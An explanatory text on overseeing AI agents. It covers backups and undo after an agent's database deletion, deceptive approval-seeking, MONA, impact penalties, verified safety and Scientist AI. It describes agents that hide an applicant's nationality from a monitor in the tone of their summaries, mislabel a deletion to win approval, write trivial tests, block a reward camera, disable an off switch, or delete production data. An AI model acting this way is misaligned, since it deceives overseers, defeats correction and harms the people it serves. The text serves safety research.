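A snapshot, or saved copy of a system's state, can repair damage that nobody predicted, as long as it is recent enough and the agent can't delete it. Railway's later documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends separate database exports, called logical dumps, as protection against losing the volume. An export stored with another provider, under a credential the agent couldn't find, would have survived the PocketOS deletion.

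The backup schedule determines how much work a restore can lose. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly backups for a month. Someone who restores last night's copy loses every change made since, and someone who discovers the damage after ten days has to use a weekly copy. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by also keeping a log of changes, which the database can replay up to just before the mistake. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced an early release of this feature for MySQL databases.

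The same update made Railway's sandboxes generally available. These are isolated virtual machines for agents to work in. A user can save a checkpoint of the files, fork the machine to try several approaches in parallel, or connect it to existing databases over a private network. Restoring a checkpoint recovers the files in the sandbox, but not a row the agent deleted from a connected production database.

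PocketOS ran into a similar problem when it first restored its three-month-old backup. Recent customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company Stripe still had their records and was billing them. Crane expected that matching the two systems would take weeks. Restoring a backup can create new errors when other systems have kept operating from the state that the restore removes.

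If no snapshot covers a system, an agent may be able to reverse its action with a second action, which database researchers call a compensating action. For example, it could cancel an order it had placed or move an archive back to its original location. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues based GoEX, an early proposal for LLM agents, on this idea. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge a command beforehand. They designed GoEX to let users undo actions after reviewing them, and to limit the possible damage where undo isn't available.

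Compensation rarely restores everything. A refund returns the price of a flight, but the seat may be gone and the new fare may be higher. The reverse action can also fail, or need information that the agent didn't save. For example, to restore a setting, the agent has to record the old value before changing it. The agent should also test the undo on something unimportant before relying on it.

The order of the steps can reduce the risk. When moving the archive to a second disk, the agent should copy it, confirm that the copy opens, point the programs to the new location, and delete the original last. Until the agent deletes the original, anyone can return to the old arrangement. A person who approves only the deletion can also see evidence that the copy works, which didn't exist when the agent made its plan.

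### What nobody can take back

A message that has reached its recipient is the simplest example of an action that can't be undone. Email software can hold a message for a few seconds and let the sender cancel it, but only because it hasn't sent the message yet. Once someone has read the message, a second one can correct it but can't make the reader forget it.

Disclosing data is also hard to undo. If an agent publishes a customer's address, deleting the page stops new visitors from finding it but doesn't remove copies that others have made. If it reveals a password, the owner can change the password to prevent further use, but an intruder keeps whatever they have already downloaded. Restoring a snapshot doesn't help, because the original data is intact and the harm comes from someone else having it.

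An action that can be undone may still do permanent harm before anyone undoes it. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. Developers should therefore treat an outage of a hospital system as more serious than an outage of a test server, even if both have perfect backups.

A person has to check messages, disclosures and similar actions before they take effect. An agent can save an email as a draft, with the recipients and attachments visible to the person who decides whether to send it. The approval should cover only that exact version, so any later change to the text, attachments or recipients requires a new approval.

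## Whether longer planning makes an agent easier or harder to oversee

A person who approves an agent's email can read the exact text before the agent sends it. An agent that plans ahead could also show them which alternatives it considered and what it expects each one to do, which should make it easier to oversee than a reactive agent. But many safety researchers worry more about agents that plan far ahead, because these agents can find plans that their overseers don't understand.

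Part of the disagreement arises because "longer planning" can mean either that an agent predicts further ahead or that its developers reward it for later results. Whatever its goal, an agent on the full server could predict that the security team will ask for the logs on Monday, just as a forecaster predicts the weather without trying to change it. But if its developers train it on whether the disk is still below 80 per cent a month later, it has a reason to influence what happens during that month, including what people do.

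### What each argument assumes

Planning can make an agent easier to oversee because an overseer can read its predictions before it acts. An overseer who sees "loss of the only record of recent access" in the planning agent's table of predictions for its three candidate actions can stop the deletion while the logs still exist. The overseer can also compare the saved predictions with what happened and learn where the world model is weak. This works only if the prediction includes the harm, the overseer reads and understands it, and the agent chose its action because of what it predicted. The first two conditions often fail, because world models miss delayed effects and people can trust plausible plans that they shouldn't.

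The argument against planning starts with a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Move 37, as it became known, baffled top players, who understood only later how good it was. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the move was good because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When a reward is only roughly right, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

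An agent that plans far enough ahead can also predict the overseer's reaction. Suppose the server agent needs approval, writes its own description of each action, and scores plans only by their chance of freeing the space. The numbers are invented.

| Real action | Description for the overseer | Chance of approval | Success if approved | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | "Delete the access logs" | 20% | 98% | 20% |
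| Delete the logs | "Clear old temporary files" | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Move the archive | "Move the archive" | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The agent chooses the misleading description, although nobody gave it a goal of deceiving anyone. Its search treats approval as another obstacle to a clean disk and finds the easiest way past it. A better world model makes this worse, because it predicts more accurately which descriptions people will accept.

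This second argument also depends on assumptions: that the reward differs from what people want, that the agent is capable enough to find the difference, and that its reward depends on events it can influence over several steps. The danger is much smaller if the agent is weak or the task is well specified. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further concern in his report *Scheming AIs*. He argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond its training episodes, and that such goals could motivate it to fake good behaviour.

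### Does a written plan show what drives the action?

The best evidence here comes from an experiment in which a model's written explanation appeared to omit an applicant's nationality but still conveyed it. Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that rewrite. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

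After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its summaries almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as "very low". When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that her "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

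Each summary looks like an ordinary assessment of her finances, and the bias is visible only when someone compares the two. The experimenters confirmed it by changing the nationality across many applications and measuring how far the agent's performance fell.

The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still encoded it rather than stating it openly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. If so, removing the penalty would not be enough to make the agent's explanations honest.

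How much a plan reveals also depends on the software around the model. In a planner like WebDreamer, the software executes the candidate with the highest score, so the scores determine the choice by design. The overseer can see why one candidate beat the others, but not why the model proposed those candidates or scored them as it did. The link is looser in Lu and colleagues' planner, where a final call to the model can overrule the scores. If an agent simply writes a paragraph of reasons before acting, nothing in the software ties the action to the reasons. (A reactive agent can also plan internally without writing anything.)

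An overseer can test a stated reason the way the experimenters tested the loan summaries. If the server agent says it will move the archive because the logs have no backup, the overseer can rerun the agent in a copy of the environment where a backup exists. If the agent then deletes the logs instead, the stated reason probably mattered. If it still moves the archive, the reason may have made no difference, or the agent may have had a second reason it didn't mention. The test takes extra runs and covers only the reasons the overseer thinks to vary.

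### MONA rewards one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, propose to keep the foresight but move it from the agent's training to the overseer. Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent towards actions with a high total of present and future rewards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

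MONA drops the sum and adds the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still learn actions that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see at the time why they are a good idea.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour by combining several steps that would not have earned it separately. In the first experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An LLM judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much they covered. The agent could therefore write correct but trivial tests, and then a program that did little more than pass them.

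The next table shows why the two kinds of training differ. The scores are invented, but the weight of 0.1 on the test score is real.

| First step | Judge's test score | Share of tests passed later | Ordinary RL: 0.1 × score + share passed | MONA: 0.1 × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | **0.09** |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | **1.07** | 0.07 |

An agent trained in the ordinary way gives up a little reward in the first step to gain more in the second. Under MONA, the second reward can't influence how the agent writes its tests, so even a slight preference for thorough tests is enough to make it write them. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent passed more of its own tests, but the MONA agent did better on good-quality hidden tests. The experimenters told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting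 less natural.

In the second experiment, the loan task, the agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

In the third, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera's view with a box. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version, the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of episodes and completed the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. However, the experiment calculated approval from the desired behaviour, which in effect assumed an overseer who already knew the right answer.

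Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, meaning that controlling them directly wouldn't raise the quantity it is trained on. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, so in the server example it could learn to write "clear old temporary files" if that description alone wins approval. MONA reduces this problem, because the overseer only has to judge single steps, but doesn't solve it. It also doesn't rule out bad goals that the model acquired in some other way, which is Carlsmith's concern.

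### How approval can bring the problem back

Much depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another loan experiment, the experimenters let an untrained copy of the decision-maker finish the task after each summary and used the resulting score as approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Approval now depended on an outcome that the agent could influence in a way the overseer had not noticed.

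Simulators and test copies that help at run time can cause problems when developers use them to train an agent. If developers reward an agent because a simulator showed a good result, they train it to produce whatever looks good in the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulated results among the least safe kinds, although it can't teach the agent to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Using a simulator only to block bad actions is safer, as long as nobody trains the agent on whether its actions were blocked. An agent trained to avoid alarms from a malicious-code scanner, for example, might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

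In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan (2025) questioned whether the programming experiment supported its apparent conclusion. If trivial tests had earned the same score as thorough ones, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would have depended on what the model tended to try first. Lindner agreed that the judge probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. He considers the judge a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds trivial ones odd.

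Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer judging a step usually imagines where it will lead, and may be wrong. If an AI is writing a book, the overseer might approve its first paragraph because the finished book seems likely to sell, without realising that it would sell as propaganda. The agent would then learn the first step of a long strategy through approval alone. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps would usually look strange to a person.

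Their exchange implies that oversight is worst when the overseer foresees that a plan will earn a high reward but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of the step that leads to it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad means of getting it will disapprove. Lindner thinks this will rarely happen with people but agrees that it could with a prediction market. It could also happen with many automatic predictors, particularly those that output a single score for success.

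MONA also reduces performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues write that it would make AlphaGo's famous move difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's value surprised human experts. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the lost performance. They prove that if the approval for each action equals the expert's true expected reward after that action, the trained agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner expects MONA agents to do considerably better than their overseers, since people can recognise a good research proposal that they could not have written. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that the move is a good example of what MONA would prevent an agent from learning, because professionals took it seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong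 amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, which would give a much better estimate of MONA's effect on performance than debating the move.

Developers can also compromise between MONA and ordinary training by letting the agent optimise over $M$ steps. In the camera task, lengthening the horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but too long a horizon led to hacking. A longer horizon doesn't always help at first. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that optimises over one step earns 91 and an agent that optimises over two steps earns −91.

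A later test with learned approval is not encouraging, though it is too small to settle much. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent never hacked the camera, but it did what its designer intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. (Gemini-3.7-Flash's perfect safety score under inverted forecasts had the same cause.)

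### Charging an agent for the options it destroys

MONA shortens the horizon over which an agent optimises. Impact penalties leave the horizon alone and make lasting damage expensive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty $\beta d$ from the task reward, where $\beta$ sets its weight. The distance $d$ compares the state $s_t$ that the agent has reached with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the one that would exist if it had done nothing:

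$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

$R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

For example, suppose the full server can vary only in whether the logs exist and which of two disks holds the archive. It then has four possible states.

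| Possible state | Reachable after doing nothing | After deleting the logs | After moving the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs exist, archive on first disk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logs exist, archive on second disk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logs gone, archive on first disk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logs gone, archive on second disk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty $d$** | | **0.5** | **0** |

Deleting the logs and moving the archive both bring the disk below 80 per cent and earn a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, deleting the logs scores 0.5 and moving the archive scores 1, so the agent correctly moves the archive, although nobody told it that the logs matter.

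However, the penalty does not account for how much a loss matters. Deleting worthless temporary files that nobody can restore would receive the same penalty as deleting the logs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but people would then have to say what they value, which the method was meant to avoid. The penalty also relies on the world model, so if the model wrongly predicts a backup, all four states appear reachable after the deletion and the penalty falls to zero.

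Attainable utility preservation, a related method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. Unlike the formula above, it usually penalizes gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this reduces the agent's incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

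An experiment with an off switch shows why it matters for oversight whether an agent is penalised only for losing options or also for gaining them. The switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. When the penalty was measured against a baseline in which the agent did nothing, and so was switched off, the versions penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Staying on gave them more options than the baseline, so it brought no penalty. The versions also penalised for gains left the switch alone. But penalising gains means penalising useful changes too. Freeing space on the server makes it easier to store a large file, so the agent would be penalised for doing its job.

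### What to compare the world with

Choosing the baseline causes even more trouble than choosing the measure of distance. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but then the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline, two kinds of penalty made the agent take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. On the server, the same agent might stop another program from deleting expired files.

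A second choice of baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can create another, called offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

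Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it. A single comparison would still miss delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later. Calculating their penalty therefore involves predicting two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with the latest action and one without it, and comparing them at every later step. An impact penalty can thus require long predictions, even though it is meant to restrain an agent that pursues distant goals.

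This version, combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility, performed well in the sushi and vase tests and in a third test where the agent could push a box into a corner. The tests were tiny, and the experimenters used a perfect model of each environment to predict the results of inaction. They also tuned $\beta$ separately for each test to get the best performance. Someone deploying an agent couldn't tune $\beta$ this way to protect things that nobody has listed, because they would have no score for how well the agent protects them.

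Doing nothing is also a poor standard when it would lead to disaster. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. If the full disk would corrupt a database overnight, an agent that corrupts the same database while freeing space might likewise get little penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but concede that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. Their exact method also compares all pairs of states, which is impossible for a real server.

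*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on teaching neural networks to care for others, argues that attainable utility preservation and a similar method protect the agent's own options when they should protect the people it affects from harm. For example, an agent that publishes a customer's address may still be able to achieve all its auxiliary goals, so the penalty could be close to zero. The paper proposes ruling out unacceptable harm first and letting the agent pursue its objective within that limit. This avoids trading harm against reward, but somebody has to define the harm in advance.

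### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, asks for more than a forecast that looks harmless. Its proposed systems have three parts:

- a world model that describes how the AI system affects its environment
- a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee

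The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where possible, it should include too many outcomes rather than too few.

On the server, the specification might require that at least one copy of every access log exists at all times. An ordinary world model predicts the most likely state, which may be wrong about the backup. A cautious one returns the set $\hat S(s,a)$ of all states it can't rule out, and the verifier allows the action only if every state in that set meets the specification. If nobody has confirmed that a backup exists, the set includes a state in which no copy of the logs remains, and the verifier rejects the deletion. The agent can then look for the backup and propose the deletion again.

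With this approach, a missing fact that would lead a planner to make a confident mistake instead leads the verifier to reject the plan. Longer plans also become easier to accept, because the overseer checks the specification and the proof instead of following every step. The overseer could therefore accept even a plan as surprising as AlphaGo's move.

The obvious objection is that the proof applies to the model and not to the server. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification within $n$ steps is at most $p$ according to the model. If the model's probability for any set of outcomes can be off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, the real chance can be as high as

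$$p + n\epsilon.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the bound is 2% for a plan of 10 steps and 11% for a plan of 100. The guarantee weakens as plans get longer, and it disappears if nobody knows $\epsilon$. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

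Supporters reply that developers could train such models and measure their error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which the models' abstraction error could be measured, and in which agents used learned models to improve with a guarantee of safety. It proposes that agents refine a predictive model as they interact with their environment, while building a simpler symbolic version that software can check. Model error is the right quantity to address, but the paper sets out a vision and does not report a working system for an environment as open-ended as a company's servers.

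Specifications are the other weak point. "Keep a copy of every log" is easy to check, but somebody has to think of it. An agent that follows this rule could also still email the logs to a stranger. A broader rule such as "do nothing that the company would regret" covers both cases but is too vague for the verifier to prove. The approach therefore looks most practical for narrow rules about well-understood systems, where a simple permission can often do the same job.

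### A predictor without goals of its own

In the approval example, the agent that described the deletion also stood to gain from its approval. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes separating these roles by using Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals. As a guardrail, it could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The agent's planning could extend any distance ahead, and the overseer's forecast would come from a system that gains nothing from the action being approved.

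A predictor without goals can still lack facts, such as whether the server has a backup, and an agent that searches through many plans could still find a harmful one that the predictor misjudges. The LLM guardrails tested so far miss many violations, but they are ordinary models with special prompts or training, so their results don't show that Scientist AI would fail.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If the guardrail forecasts that a migration will fail and the software therefore cancels it, the migration never succeeds, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A predictor trained on such records could appear accurate because of its own influence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this danger with election forecasts that sway voters. They want to keep this influence out of the system's predictions, and suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to withhold answers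 that would affect the world in unethical ways. But a guardrail has to affect the world to be useful, so developers would also need to let some flagged actions run in a test environment to learn how often the guardrail is wrong.

The paper describes Scientist AI as "safe by design" but also explains how someone could turn it into an agent. A user could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This would create an agent loop around a predictor, much as WebDreamer did with GPT-4o, and a better predictor would make the loop work better. Bengio and colleagues warn that people might do this for military or economic reasons. Keeping the system non-agentic would therefore depend on controlling who can put it in such a loop, as well as on how its developers train it.
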